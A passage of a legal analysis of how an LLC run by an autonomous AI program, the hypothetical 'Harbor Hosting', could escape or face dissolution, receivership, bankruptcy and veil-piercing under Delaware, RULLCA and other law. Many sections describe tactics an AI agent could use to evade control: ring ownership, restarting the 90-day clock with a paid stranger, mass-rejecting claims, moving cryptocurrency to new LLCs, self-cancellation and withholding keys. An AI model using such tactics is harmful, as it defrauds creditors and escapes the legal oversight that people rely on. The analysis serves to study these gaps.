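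Hardly anyone would notice the dissolution. As New York's highest court put it in a 1935 railroad case that Bayern quotes, "Change of status is invisible to the world." The state's register, which need not list members, would look the same on day 91 as on the day before the founder resigned. In Minnesota, outsiders are treated as knowing about a dissolution 90 days after a statement of dissolution takes effect, but someone has to file that statement, and here only the program is left to do it. The IRS should learn within 60 days that its named contact has given up control, though it has no role in dissolving LLCs. A bank might find out if it asked for updated ownership records. Customers would probably find out only in a lawsuit, when a court demanded the operating agreement and worked out that the company had dissolved months or years earlier.

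If Bayern is right, a waiver in the operating agreement means that day 90 passes without legal effect. If he is wrong, the company dissolves without anyone knowing. A cautious drafter might avoid the question by relying on the word "consecutive" in the 90-day rule. RULLCA lets a person become a member in whatever way the operating agreement provides, so the agreement could let the program admit a paid stranger on day 80 and have the stranger resign the next day. On a literal reading, the count would then restart from zero. A judge might dismiss this as a sham, but would first have to learn that it had happened.

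In Delaware, the same resignation would dissolve the company on March 1 unless a new member joined in time. A founder who resigns in good health normally has no executor or other personal representative, so the person who would usually keep the company going might not exist. The company would then depend on a clause in the agreement that provides for a new member.

### Why ring ownership never starts the clock

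The founder can avoid the dispute by having Harbor Hosting and a second LLC admit each other as members before the founder resigns. Neither company is then left without a member, so the founder needs no waiver, and the differences between RULLCA, Delaware and New York on this rule no longer matter.

Most of Scherer's textual objections no longer apply either. Each company is an organization of "one or more persons", and each has a member that can, at least on paper, choose a manager and agree to an operating agreement. An opponent would have to argue that the statutes require a human somewhere in the chain of ownership, but the 90-day rule contains no such requirement.

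A ring has a weakness because each company is the other's only member. If a state ended the second LLC's legal existence, Harbor Hosting would presumably have no member from that day, and its own 90 days would begin. The program could prevent this by admitting a third LLC in time, if the operating agreement allowed it.

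## Dissolution ordered by a court or by the state

Ring ownership keeps the 90-day period from starting, and a waiver may do the same for a memberless LLC. Someone then has to act to end the company. A member can petition a court, an attorney general can sue, or the state can dissolve a company that has not paid its taxes or has lost its registered agent. Whether any of this happens to Harbor Hosting depends heavily on who owns it.

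### What a member has to prove

Moll's *Judicial Dissolution of the Limited Liability Company* compares the grounds on which members could ask a court to dissolve an LLC as of August 2017. It covers 56 statutes, from the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five model acts. In 54 of them, a court can dissolve a company when it is "not reasonably practicable" to carry on the business in line with its governing documents. Unlawful or fraudulent conduct is a ground in 29, and oppression, meaning unfair treatment of a member by those in control, is a ground in 24. Delaware's statute has only the "not reasonably practicable" ground.

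The usual case under that ground is a deadlock. Strine, then a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, ordered dissolution of a company whose two equal owners disagreed about its future and had no way under their agreement to break the tie. Harbor Hosting has no such deadlock because its operating agreement requires it to do whatever the program decides. It therefore complies with its agreement for as long as the program runs, even while it is losing customers' files. A New York appeals court, in a 2010 decision that Bayern quotes, would dissolve a deadlocked LLC only if it "cannot effectively operate under the operating agreement" to achieve its purpose. The court also accepted financial failure as a reason, which would be more useful to a member seeking to dissolve Harbor Hosting, since the company has $500,000 and owes $900,000.

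RULLCA allows dissolution for unlawful conduct in two situations. The first is when all or substantially all of the company's activities are unlawful. This ground suits a company run by software because the court doesn't have to determine who made the decisions, but it wouldn't cover a company that sells storage honestly to most customers and cheats a few. The second is when the managers or controlling members act illegally or fraudulently. A program is neither a manager nor a member, so a court would have to find a human or a company behind it. Bayern leaves open whether fraud, which requires human intent, would be too hard to police in software-run companies.

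A court's decree dissolves the company and begins its winding-up. Delaware's procedure for revoking a dissolution covers dissolutions caused by a members' vote or the loss of the last member, but it does not mention those ordered by a court, so the program could not use it to reverse the judge's decision.

The time a court takes varies. In a 2008 Delaware case, the judge froze the companies' assets ten days after the petition and ruled on the main legal questions within three months. In another, the court took six months just to decide whether the petitioner was entitled to seek dissolution. Judges are reluctant to grant these petitions, which Bayern attributes partly to a fear of destroying a productive business.

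### Who may ask

A sole human member seldom needs to petition a court for dissolution, because a member can normally dissolve the company by consent. A petition matters when members disagree, or when they have adopted rules that can block them from dissolving the company themselves.

Judicial dissolution matters much less for a memberless LLC. Under the Delaware Code, a court can decree dissolution only on an application "by or for a member or manager", and a memberless LLC run by software has neither. A customer with an unpaid claim cannot apply. In 2007, the Court of Chancery would not even let a self-described creditor join a dissolution case that others had started. Bayern treats this gap as a strength of his design, and asks what standing the neighbors of his house-buying robot would have to sue.

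The 2008 case bears on LLCs that own one another in a ring. In *R&R Capital, LLC v. Buck & Doe Run Valley Farms, LLC*, Chandler (2008), then head of the Court of Chancery, ruled on a petition to dissolve nine LLCs that owned land and racehorses. The petitioners had invested more than $9.7 million, but a manager named Linda Merritt had sole power to run the companies, and they accused her of fraud. Two of the nine belonged to another of the LLCs, so the petitioners were members of the parent but not of those two. Chandler found no authority that lets a parent's member dissolve its subsidiary, and he rejected that part of the petition.

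In a ring, Harbor Hosting's only member is the second LLC. The second LLC could petition, but the same program decides what it does. Chandler assumed, without deciding, that someone else might apply on a member's behalf. If a court had already put a receiver in charge of the second LLC, that receiver could perhaps petition to dissolve Harbor Hosting.

### Giving up the right to petition

In the other seven companies, the petitioners were members but had signed agreements waiving their right to seek dissolution. Chandler enforced those agreements. He reasoned that the statute is permissive, since it uses the word "may" for a court's power to order dissolution, and that the waiver did not harm outsiders, since creditors keep a separate right to request a receiver once a company has been cancelled. He also saw a business reason for the waiver, because lenders often treat a dissolution petition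 as a default on the loan, and a single angry member could otherwise endanger all of a company's borrowing.

Five years later, in *Huatuco v. Satellite Healthcare*, the same court found a waiver of the right to petition for dissolution in an agreement that did not expressly contain one. New York Business Divorce's *Contractarianism Gone Wild in Delaware* (2014) asks whether that took freedom of contract too far. The ruling helps the organizers of an LLC with vetogates, who could have all the members give up that right when they join. RULLCA gives organizers less room to do this because it protects a member's right to seek dissolution for illegal conduct.

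Chandler thought the waiver was safe because Delaware does not let members give up the implied covenant of good faith, a basic duty of fair dealing between the parties to a contract. He wrote that there was "no chance" of members being trapped by others who acted in bad faith, and he faulted the petitioners for not suing Merritt. This reasoning assumes that a person like Merritt made the decisions and can be sued. If a program makes the decisions, a trapped member has nobody to accuse of bad faith except the other members, who may have done nothing since they joined.

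### Whether equity can fill the gap

The Court of Chancery is a court of equity, with a power inherited from the English chancery to grant remedies where ordinary legal rules offer no adequate one. *In re Carlisle Etcetera LLC* (Laster, 2015) held that this power includes dissolving an LLC at the request of someone the statute does not allow to petition for dissolution.

Two companies each put $11.1 million into Carlisle, a women's clothing business. One of them transferred its half to a subsidiary for tax reasons. The other company knew about the transfer and treated the subsidiary as a member, but never formally admitted it. The subsidiary was therefore only an assignee, which holds a member's financial rights but not a member's powers. The four-person board then split two against two, and the chief executive, who came from the other company, ran Carlisle without oversight. When the subsidiary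 asked the court to dissolve Carlisle, the other company argued that the subsidiary had no right to ask.

Laster agreed that the statute gave it no such right but allowed the petition to continue in equity, without ordering dissolution at that stage. Much of his reasoning would apply to a company run by software. He reasoned that because only the state can grant some of an LLC's powers, such as limited liability and a potentially endless life, the state "retains an interest in that entity" and in its courts' ability to dissolve it. He added that waiving the statutory right to petition does not by itself waive the equitable one. He also wrote that dissolution affects outsiders and is "not a purely private affair", which is hard to reconcile with Chandler's view that outsiders have no interest in it.

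But the petitioner in *Carlisle* was an owner in everything but form. The nearest equivalent at Harbor Hosting would be a founder who resigned but kept the right to the profits. A founder who gave up everything, as Bayern's method requires, would look much more like an outsider.

Customers would find it harder to get a court to dissolve the LLC. Laster distinguished creditors from his petitioner because Delaware's supreme court had already ruled that creditors of an insolvent LLC cannot sue on its behalf, given their many other remedies. They can sue for their money, seek an injunction or challenge improper transfers. A judge would probably tell Harbor Hosting's customers to use those remedies. If they won but could not collect because the program held the only key to the cryptocurrency, they could argue that the remedies had proved inadequate. That seems the best argument for extending *Carlisle*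 to outsiders, but no court appears to have accepted it.

The court has since been reluctant to go further. Morris James' *Chancery Denies Non-Member, Non-Manager's Bid for Equitable Dissolution of LLC* describes a 2020 case about a company formed to build a solar power plant in Nevada. The company defaulted on funding from the U.S. Department of Energy, which foreclosed. A business that had controlled the project indirectly, but was neither a member nor a manager, then asked the court to dissolve the company, and the judge refused. The opinion, as quoted by LexBlog, requires such a petitioner to explain "in a convincing manner" why equity should override the plain language of the statute and the company's agreement.

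The company in *Carlisle* also differs from a memberless LLC in a way that helps the program. Laster objected to the unsupervised chief executive partly because the company was no longer following its own agreement, which gave control to the board. Harbor Hosting's agreement deliberately gives control to the program.

### Action by an attorney general

Since 2018, the Delaware Code has allowed the state's attorney general to ask the Court of Chancery to cancel an LLC's certificate of formation for "abuse or misuse" of its powers, privileges or existence. After cancelling the certificate, the court can appoint someone to wind up the company, although winding-up usually comes before cancellation. Many states can also bring a much older suit, *quo warranto* (Latin for "by what authority"), which requires a company to justify its right to exist or to use a particular power.

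The Delaware power is broad as written. It requires no conviction, and nothing in it lets an operating agreement waive it. But the state's early cases all followed findings that someone else had already made.

The first involved Backpage, a website that had pleaded guilty to crimes related to human trafficking. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Backpage.com to Lose Delaware LLC Formations* (2019), the state filed in November 2018 and got a judgment in June 2019, with the companies' consent. By then the business had stopped operating. At the request of federal prosecutors, the judgment delayed the cancellation until 31 days after the criminal charges were resolved.

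The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, sought to dissolve 15 more companies in September 2019. Some belonged to Paul Manafort, Richard Gates and Michael Cohen, associates of Donald Trump who had pleaded guilty to federal crimes. A federal court had found that two others laundered money for Venezuelan drug traffickers, and the rest were on a federal sanctions list. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Attorney General seeks dissolution of 15 Delaware LLCs and corporations* (2019) says the state's company registry had referred these cases to her.

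The Delaware suits against companies connected to Cohen, Manafort and Gates took about a year even without opposition. Delaware Public Media's *Cohen connected LLCs in Delaware dissolved* (2020) reported the dissolution of Cohen's two LLCs in early October 2020. Manafort and Gates never answered the complaint, and the court ruled against their six companies by default later that month, 13 months after the filing. An agent that didn't answer a complaint would also lose by default, but it could keep trading for most of that time unless the state obtained an interim order.

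The record offers less guidance on a company like Harbor Hosting. Losing customers' files and failing to compensate them is a breach of contract or carelessness, and an attorney general would struggle to call it an abuse of the LLC form. Deliberate fraud would make a much stronger case, but prosecutors would first have to prove it without a human to convict. The state could also argue that running a company with no owner is itself a misuse of its "existence". The wording seems broad enough to allow that argument, which would directly test Bayern's idea, but Delaware has not tried it in any of these cases.

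Only the state where an LLC was formed can cancel its certificate of formation. If Harbor Hosting is a Delaware company and its customers live in Ohio, Ohio's attorney general can sue it and try to keep it from doing business in Ohio, but cannot cancel its Delaware certificate.

### Two New York cases

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has twice sought an outcome close to dissolution against a well-known organization. The companies disputed the claims about their conduct in both cases, unlike in Delaware's, so these cases are better evidence of how willing judges are to end a business that is still operating.

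James sued the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, in August 2020, accusing its executives of diverting tens of millions of dollars. New York Business Divorce's *New York Judge Spares NRA Corporate Death Penalty* (2022) explains that she relied on New York's statute for nonprofit corporations, which does not govern LLCs. On March 2, 2022, Justice Joel Cohen dismissed her request for dissolution before any trial but let the rest of the lawsuit proceed.

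Cohen said the accusations told "a grim story of greed, self-dealing, and lax financial oversight" (Brooklyn Eagle, *Judge blocks NY's bid to shutter NRA, but lawsuit continues*, 2022), but he held that fines, restitution and similar remedies could deal with them. Crowell & Moring's *New York Supreme Court Shoots Down New York Attorney General's Bid* (2022) adds that corruption among the leaders, even if James proved it, would not amount to the public harm that justifies a "corporate death penalty".

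The other case was James's civil fraud suit against Donald Trump and his companies, the Trump Organization. In September 2023, Justice Arthur Engoron ruled that they had persistently overstated the value of their assets to banks and insurers. He cancelled the companies' New York business certificates and called for receivers to manage the dissolution of the LLCs. The statute he relied on mentions certificates for doing business under an assumed name, so it was unclear whether cancelling them would dissolve a company.

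An appeals court suspended the cancellation within two weeks. In February 2024, Engoron withdrew it because he had decided that an independent monitor and a compliance director would be enough. In August 2025, the appeals court threw out a financial penalty that had grown to about $500 million but kept restrictions on how the defendants could do business.

Both cases suggest that judges will look for a milder remedy before they dissolve a working business. The milder remedies in these cases required people to repay money, give up a position or cooperate with a monitor. In a memberless LLC, a judge could fine the company but would have no executive to remove or threaten with contempt of court. Dissolution also wouldn't hurt innocent owners or staff, because there are none. Harbor Hosting's victims are also members of the public, whereas the NRA's executives had allegedly taken money from their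 own organization. A judge might therefore dissolve Harbor Hosting more readily than either of these defendants, if an attorney general brought the case.

### Missing taxes, reports and registered agents

The state can also end a company for neglecting its paperwork, without proving that it harmed anyone. Delaware does this by canceling an LLC's certificate if its annual tax is still unpaid three years after the due date. The tax is $400 for every LLC and is due on June 1. An LLC that misses the date owes another $200 plus interest of 1.5 percent a month. It also loses its good standing, so it cannot bring a lawsuit in the state's courts, though its contracts remain valid.

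The attorney general has a much faster power after three months of nonpayment, and can give the company five days' notice and ask the Court of Chancery for an injunction against doing any business, in Delaware or elsewhere. On paper, this is one of the quickest ways to halt an LLC's lawful trading, and an unpaid bill of a few hundred dollars is enough to trigger it. The company can have the injunction lifted by paying the tax, the penalties and the cost of the application.

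Losing a registered agent can lead to cancellation sooner, in about two months. An agent who resigns without naming a successor must give the company 30 days' notice before filing the resignation, which takes effect 30 days after it is filed. If the company has not named a replacement by then, the state cancels its certificate. Creditors can still serve lawsuits on the Secretary of State.

This rule can affect a memberless LLC because every Delaware LLC must give its registered agent the name, business address and telephone number of a human being who is authorized to receive its messages. If it does not, the registered agent may resign. A founder who disappears would leave this position empty. But the contact does not have to be a member or have any control, so the lawyer whom Bayern suggests hiring in advance could serve as the contact. If the company acted as its own registered agent instead,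 its office would have to be generally open, since the statute rules out a purely virtual one.

RULLCA adds a duty to file regular reports. Under its 2006 text, if a company is more than 60 days late with a report or a fee, the state may send it a notice and dissolve it if it doesn't fix the problem within another 60 days. The company can apply for reinstatement within two years, and if it succeeds, the dissolution is treated as if it had never happened.

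Delaware also lets a company revive after the state has cancelled it over taxes or a missing registered agent. The company must file a certificate of revival, pay a $180 fee and settle what it owed. Revival validates everything the company did in the meantime. The revival section does not list cancellations that an attorney general won in court, which may explain why Jennings sued two of Manafort's LLCs that the state had already cancelled for lacking a registered agent. The Delaware Department of Justice's *DOJ secures Manafort and Gates-connected entity dissolutions* (2020) says a court order ensures that the LLCs "can never again be used in such schemes".

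An AI agent can avoid dissolution under these rules by paying the LLC's tax on time and keeping a registered agent, regardless of what the company does, who owns it or whether a human is in charge. The rules catch owners who forget or lose interest, but software can easily pay a fixed bill on a fixed date. They are more useful once the AI agent has stopped working. If a server company shuts off Harbor Hosting's program and nobody takes over, the tax will go unpaid and the state will remove the LLC from the register within a few years, without anyone having to sue.

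### Bayern's answer

Bayern accepts that an autonomous company can still be "dissolved by the state", and he has also pointed to judicial administration and reformation as ways for courts to police such companies. In judicial administration, a court appoints someone to take over management of the company. In reformation, the court rewrites an agreement to match the purpose behind it.

He is right that the state keeps the power to dissolve. None of his structures affects Delaware's law on abuse of the LLC form, and Laster's opinion supports the general idea that a company cannot escape the courts of the state that created it. But someone must ask for each of these remedies, and most outsiders lack standing. That leaves the attorney general, who in Delaware has mostly acted after others had already investigated for a criminal case or a sanctions listing.

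Reformation is also difficult because courts normally use it when a written contract fails to record what the parties agreed, for example because of a drafting mistake. Harbor Hosting's agreement contains no mistake, because the founder wanted the program to decide everything. Reformation would be more promising if the agreement stated a purpose, such as safe file storage, and the program had moved into something else. A judge could then add a condition that the program's decisions bind the company only when they serve that purpose. The condition could give suppliers and banks a reason to stop treating the program's instructions as the company's, although it would not change the software.

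### Harbor Hosting under each structure

The table assumes that Harbor Hosting is a Delaware company, that its taxes are paid and that it has a registered agent.

| Structure | Petition by a member | Attorney general | Administrative cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-owned LLC | Available, but a sole member can usually dissolve the company without a court | Available for abuse of the LLC form | Only if the owner or the program neglects the paperwork |
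| Memberless LLC | Nobody qualifies under the statute; a founder who kept a financial interest might qualify in equity | Available, and the most realistic route | Only after neglect, including failure to name a human contact if the registered agent then resigns |
| Ring-owned LLCs | Only the other LLC qualifies, and the program controls it | Available, but the state must act against each LLC | Only after neglect, with two taxes and two registered agents to maintain |

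If a human owns Harbor Hosting, the owner can dissolve it on the day the customers complain, but the customers can't force the owner to do so. An owner who expects the business to recover, or who wants to keep collecting profits, may prefer to keep it open and let the customers sue. If four friendly members have set up vetogates and waived their rights, a member who later wants to dissolve the company would have to rely on *Carlisle* and persuade a judge that the court can still order dissolution in equity despite the waiver.

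If Harbor Hosting is memberless, the customers' best hope of ending it is to interest the attorney general, but their $900,000 in unpaid claims is small compared with the $75 million that Manafort's companies helped to launder. They might do better, though, to argue in an ordinary lawsuit that the company dissolved automatically when its founder left. Delaware's wording supports this argument, and a court could decide the question without anyone petitioning for dissolution.

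Ring ownership removes that argument and gives the state more work. The attorney general can sue both LLCs together if the second is also a Delaware company, but if it is in another state, that state's authorities would have to end it. A default judgment took 13 months in the Manafort case, whereas Delaware offers one-hour processing of a new LLC's certificate for up to $2,500 on top of the $70 filing fee. The ring could form a third company and move the business there before the court had ruled, and an order cancelling the first two would not cancel the third.

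## Winding up, receivers and the company's assets

After dissolution, Harbor Hosting still has $300,000 in the bank and $200,000 in cryptocurrency, and still owes its customers $900,000. Someone has to collect the money and distribute it, and the statutes are mostly written on the assumption that a human will do this.

### What a dissolved company may still do

Under the Code of the District of Columbia, a dissolved LLC can bring and defend lawsuits, settle disputes and sell its property. It can also keep its business open for a reasonable time, because a working business usually sells for more than its assets would separately. A buyer might pay for Harbor Hosting's customer contracts while people still store files there, but would pay much less after the service had been offline for a month.

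The statute doesn't say how long a company may keep operating while it winds up. Courts have addressed this mostly in partnership disputes, and they have been generous. In 2000, Missouri's supreme court accepted that a dissolved partnership might stay in business for a "short, long or indefinite period of time". An Ohio appeals court held in 1972 that partners with a valuable lease could operate under it until it expired, if they had no other way to benefit from it. An agent could probably sell storage for months by arguing that this preserved the company's value, but new five-year contracts would be harder to justify.

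### Winding-up step by step

1. **Collect the assets.** For Harbor Hosting, these are the bank balance, the cryptocurrency, unpaid customer bills and any refund on prepaid server time.
2. **Notify claimants.** Under the Code of the District of Columbia, the company may write to the claimants it knows about and set a deadline at least 120 days after they receive the notice. A customer who misses the deadline loses the claim. If the company rejects a claim that arrived in time, the customer has 90 days to sue. For everyone else, the company can publish a newspaper notice, which cuts off claims after three years in the District and after five under the statute printed by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes.
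3. **Pay creditors.** The Delaware Code requires payment in order of legal priority. If the money runs short, creditors of equal rank share it in proportion to what the company owes them. The company must also provide for pending lawsuits and for claims likely to surface within ten years of dissolution.
4. **Distribute what is left.** Members get back their contributions and then share the rest. A Delaware member who knowingly takes money that should have gone to creditors must return it, though the company generally has only three years to sue.
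5. **Cancel the company.** In Delaware, an authorized person files a certificate of cancellation. States that follow RULLCA use a statement of termination.

The notice procedure gives a lot of power to whoever runs it. A program could send every customer a 120-day notice and then reject every claim it received. Each customer would have 90 days to start a lawsuit, which hardly anyone would do over a few hundred dollars. A human owner could do this too, but software can do it to thousands of people at almost no cost.

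### Who winds up the company

In Delaware, a manager who did not wrongfully dissolve the company winds it up. If the company has no manager, the members do so, or they approve someone else by a majority of the interest in profits. The Court of Chancery can intervene and appoint a liquidating trustee if a member, a manager, or a member's personal representative or assignee applies and shows good reason. The operating agreement can change who winds up the company, so a drafter could try to assign this role to the program too.

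The Code of the District of Columbia has a separate order of responsibility for a dissolved company with no members:

1. The legal representative of the last member, such as a dead member's executor, may wind up the company.
2. If the representative declines or fails to act, the transferees who hold most of the rights to distributions can appoint someone.
3. If nobody has been appointed within a reasonable time, a transferee can ask the court to appoint someone.

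The court can also appoint someone when a member has petitioned for dissolution. Neither statute lists creditors. If Harbor Hosting's founder is alive and gave up every right to distributions, the company has no executor and no transferees, so nobody qualifies.

The program would then probably keep running the company. Under RULLCA's default rules, dissolution does not change how a company is governed, and the operating agreement still directs Harbor Hosting to do whatever the program decides. A well-behaved program could sell the business and pay every customer a fair share. If the program ignored the duty to wind up, the company would be breaking the law, but these provisions give customers no way to replace the program.

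Customers in the District can at least make the dissolution public. The District requires a dissolved company to file a statement of dissolution. If the company doesn't, anyone harmed by that failure can ask the court to have the statement filed unsigned. Banks and suppliers will then probably be more cautious about dealing with the company.

The program may also be able to undo the dissolution. The District lets a company rescind its dissolution if every member consents, and the business then resumes as if the company had never dissolved. If the operating agreement lets the program admit a paid stranger as the only member, that stranger's consent might be enough. A company can't rescind a dissolution by a court or the state, so a judge's order protects customers better than a missed 90-day deadline does.

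### Receivers

A receiver appointed under the Delaware Code can do most of what the program did for the company. The receiver takes charge of the company's property, collects debts owed to it, sues in its name and can hire others to help. "Any creditor" or anyone else who shows good cause may apply for a receiver. In the 2008 racehorse case, Chandler refused to dismiss the petitioners' request for a receiver over the two companies they had no standing to dissolve.

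This right applies only after someone has filed a certificate of cancellation. If the agent never files one, Harbor Hosting can remain dissolved for years, and customers cannot use this section during that time, though they can still sue the company. A customer who wins a judgment can have the company's bank account seized. The customer can also ask the court to appoint a receiver to enforce the judgment, but judges usually want simpler methods to have failed first.

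Ring ownership gives customers another possible remedy, because Harbor Hosting's ownership of the second LLC is an asset. A customer with an unpaid judgment against Harbor Hosting can ask for a charging order, which redirects to the customer any distributions the second LLC would pay Harbor Hosting. If those payments won't cover the debt within a reasonable time, a court in the District can order a sale of Harbor Hosting's interest. If Harbor Hosting was the sole member, the buyer replaces it as a full member. A human could therefore buy the second LLC, which is Harbor Hosting's only member.

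The buyer would still be bound by an operating agreement that defers to the program. But a new member could ask the court to dissolve the second LLC, using the grounds for dissolution that no agreement can remove, and the person appointed to wind it up would then act for Harbor Hosting's owner. This route is long and depends on where the second LLC was formed. In Minnesota, the buyer gets only the right to distributions.

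### Involuntary bankruptcy

Bankruptcy is probably the customers' best tool, because it is federal, creditors can start it themselves, and it does not depend on who owns the company. The U.S. Code's *Involuntary cases* lets three or more creditors file a petition against a company, or just one if the company has fewer than 12 eligible creditors. The petitioning creditors' unsecured claims must total at least $21,050, a minimum that the Judicial Conference of the United States set from April 1, 2025, in *Adjustment of Certain Dollar Amounts Applicable to Bankruptcy Cases* (2025).

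Those claims must be free of any genuine dispute about whether the company owes the money or how much. According to the article *Involuntary Bankruptcy*, a dispute over any part of a claim has disqualified that creditor since 2005. This could disqualify Harbor Hosting's customers, since the program could plausibly dispute the value of a lost folder of photographs. A customer with a court judgment, or a supplier with an unpaid invoice, would be a safer petitioner. Creditors whose petition fails may have to pay the company's costs and legal fees, plus damages if they filed in bad faith.

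If nobody answers the petition in time, the court must grant it. If the company contests the petition, the creditors generally have to show that the company is not paying its debts as they fall due. A trustee then takes over and sells the assets.

Under the U.S. Code's *Bankruptcy* title, filing the petition triggers an automatic stay that applies to everyone with a claim. Creditors must stop suing the company over old debts, enforcing judgments and seizing its property. Suppose Harbor Hosting owed ten customers $90,000 each and they could reach only the $300,000 in its bank account. Without a stay, the three fastest would collect in full, the fourth would get $30,000 and the other six nothing. Under the stay, they all wait, and the trustee pays each of them the same share.

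The stay does not block criminal cases or a government's use of its regulatory powers, so an attorney general could continue a suit to end the company. But a supplier, such as a data center that wanted to cut off Harbor Hosting over old bills, might need the bankruptcy court's permission, because the stay also covers attempts to control the company's property, which can include its contracts.

Until the court grants the petition, the stay restrains creditors, but the company can keep trading and can buy and sell property. This protects the owner of a business run by people from a malicious filing, but at Harbor Hosting it also lets the program go on spending the cryptocurrency. Creditors can ask for an interim trustee to take possession of the property and operate the business. The court can appoint one only after notice to the company and a hearing, and software could empty a wallet within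 seconds of reading the notice. The court can also order limits on the company's spending. That order would bind the bank but might not stop a program that holds its own key.

A memberless LLC should be eligible for bankruptcy even after it has dissolved, until it is cancelled. Only a "person" can be a debtor, and the Bankruptcy Code defines the term to include individuals, partnerships and corporations. LLCs are not listed, but courts accept them, and nothing in the definition requires a company to have members. State law decides whether the company exists, and a dissolved LLC exists until its cancellation.

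Cancelling an LLC can block its creditors from forcing it into bankruptcy, as the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *In re Deltech Monomers Opco, LLC* (2026) shows. Deltech, a Delaware LLC, sold nearly all its assets on December 9, 2025. On December 22 it filed a certificate of cancellation and handed its affairs to an assignee, a private party who collects what remains for creditors. Four contractors with more than $4.5 million in unpaid claims filed an involuntary petition in March 2026, arguing that the company had cancelled itself before it finished winding up. The judge dismissed the petition on May 1 because a cancelled company is no longer a person, and told the contractors to get the cancellation nullified in another court first. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Louisiana Bankruptcy Court Rules Cancelled Delaware LLC Cannot Be a Debtor* (2026) reports that he refused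 to reconsider in June.

An agent could copy this tactic. It would need an authorized person to sign the certificate, but a lawyer or filing service might do so without asking many questions. But filing the certificate also lets any creditor ask the Court of Chancery for a receiver. Customers can therefore use bankruptcy before a voluntary cancellation and Delaware receivership afterwards, although switching takes time and receivership does not bring the same automatic freeze as bankruptcy.

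The agent could also try to file a voluntary bankruptcy petition for Harbor Hosting. Morris James (2025) describes an Illinois case in which a judge dismissed a Delaware LLC's own petition because the company had not properly authorized it. An operating agreement that defers to the program might authorize the filing, but a human lawyer would still have to be satisfied that it did. An involuntary petition avoids this problem because it doesn't require the company's authorization.

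### Getting back money the agent has moved

Suppose that, a month before the petition, the program sends the $200,000 in cryptocurrency to a new LLC and gets nothing in return. A bankruptcy trustee can ask the court to undo this as a fraudulent transfer. The U.S. Code's *Fraudulent transfers and obligations* covers transfers made within two years before the petition. One ground is that the company acted with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors. For the other ground, constructive fraud, the trustee generally has to show that the company was insolvent and received less than reasonably equivalent value, but does not have to show a bad motive.

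Constructive fraud is much easier to apply to software than actual fraud because it doesn't require proof of intent. A court might struggle to decide what a program intended, or whether its intention counts as the company's. But it could easily see that a company with $500,000 in assets and $900,000 in debts gave away $200,000 for nothing. Actual fraud may still be provable, because courts also infer intent from suspicious circumstances, such as a transfer to an insider.

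The trustee can often recover older transfers by using state law. Barnes Walker's *Section 548*, a law firm's glossary entry, gives Florida's period as four years. If the program moved the cryptocurrency on March 1, 2027, creditors would have until about March 1, 2029 to file a bankruptcy petition under the federal rule, or until about March 1, 2031 under Florida's. The U.S. Code's *Limitations on avoiding powers* sets a separate deadline for bringing the lawsuit, generally two years after the court grants the petition.

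If the trustee wins the lawsuit, the court orders the recipient to return the property or pay its value. That order is useful against a person with a house and a salary. But if the recipient is another LLC run by the same program, the trustee has a second judgment against a company whose money may be just as hard to reach.

### Passwords and keys

A receiver or trustee can take over the bank account without the program's help. The bank follows the court order, freezing the $300,000 and paying it to the appointee. No bank or other intermediary holds the cryptocurrency, so the court can declare that it belongs to the creditors, but nobody can move it without the program's key.

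The collapse of QuadrigaCX, a Canadian cryptocurrency exchange, shows that a company's assets can become unreachable when the person with the passwords is gone. Its founder, Gerald Cotten, died in December 2018. His widow told a Nova Scotia court that his laptop was encrypted and that she did not know the password. The court put the company under its protection in February 2019 and appointed the accounting firm Ernst & Young to monitor it. The next day, the company accidentally sent 103 bitcoins, then worth about C$469,000, to wallets that nobody could open.

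Ernst & Young later found that most of the wallets it had identified had been empty since April 2018. In a 2020 review, Ontario Securities Commission staff concluded that Cotten's fraud had caused most of the losses. Customers were owed about C$215 million, and Ernst & Young had recovered or identified about C$46 million to pay them. Part of that came from Cotten's widow, who agreed to hand over assets worth about C$12 million.

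A missing password was only part of the trouble at QuadrigaCX, and investigators needed access to records to discover the rest. They could also question people, and a living officer who refuses to reveal a key risks jail for contempt. Harbor Hosting has no such officer. A receiver would need the data center to preserve the rented servers and hand over their contents, and would still fail to recover the key if the program had encrypted it well. Shutting the servers off too early could destroy the only copy of the key.

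### What Harbor Hosting's customers would receive

If the customers are the only creditors, they all rank equally, and nobody has a lien on the assets, each customer receives the same fraction of what they are owed. That fraction is the money recovered divided by the $900,000 owed in total. If the trustee recovers everything, it is $500,000 ÷ $900,000, or about 55.6 cents per dollar. Without the cryptocurrency, it is $300,000 ÷ $900,000, or about 33.3 cents.

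| | Cryptocurrency recovered | Cryptocurrency out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Money for customers | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Share per dollar owed | 55.6 cents | 33.3 cents |
| Payment on a $9,000 claim | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Total left unpaid | $400,000 | $600,000 |

These figures are before the trustee's fees and legal expenses, which are paid first. Every $9,000 of them reduces the payout by another cent on the dollar. Tracing the cryptocurrency and breaking into an encrypted server could easily cost tens of thousands of dollars, with no guarantee of finding the key. A trustee might reasonably decide to distribute only the bank balance.

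Customers would then have to look for a person to cover the remaining $600,000. The program would have lost its bank account, but if it still held the key and had a copy running somewhere, it could spend the other $200,000 on new servers.

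## Piercing the veil to reach whoever stands behind the company

Harbor Hosting's customers could try to collect the missing $600,000 from whoever stands behind the company by asking a court to pierce its veil. That would not close the company. In 2012, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit explained that a piercing claim accepts that the company exists and asks the court "to reach the owner's assets", after a trial judge had suggested that such a claim denies the company's legal existence.

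### The two-part test

Judges created veil-piercing, and hardly any state's corporation statute mentions it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo complained in 1926 that this area of law was "enveloped in the mists of metaphor" (quoted in Thompson 1991, *Piercing the Corporate Veil*). Courts still speak of an "alter ego" or a "mere instrumentality", but most apply a two-part test. The creditor must show that the owner and the company operated as one, which lawyers call unity of interest, and that letting the owner rely on limited liability would be fraudulent or unjust.

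Courts weigh several factors to decide whether the owner and the company operated as one, and no single factor is enough. They look at whether the owner gave the company too little money for the risks it was taking, paid personal bills from its account, or siphoned money out while creditors went unpaid. They also check whether the company followed formalities, such as holding meetings and keeping minutes.

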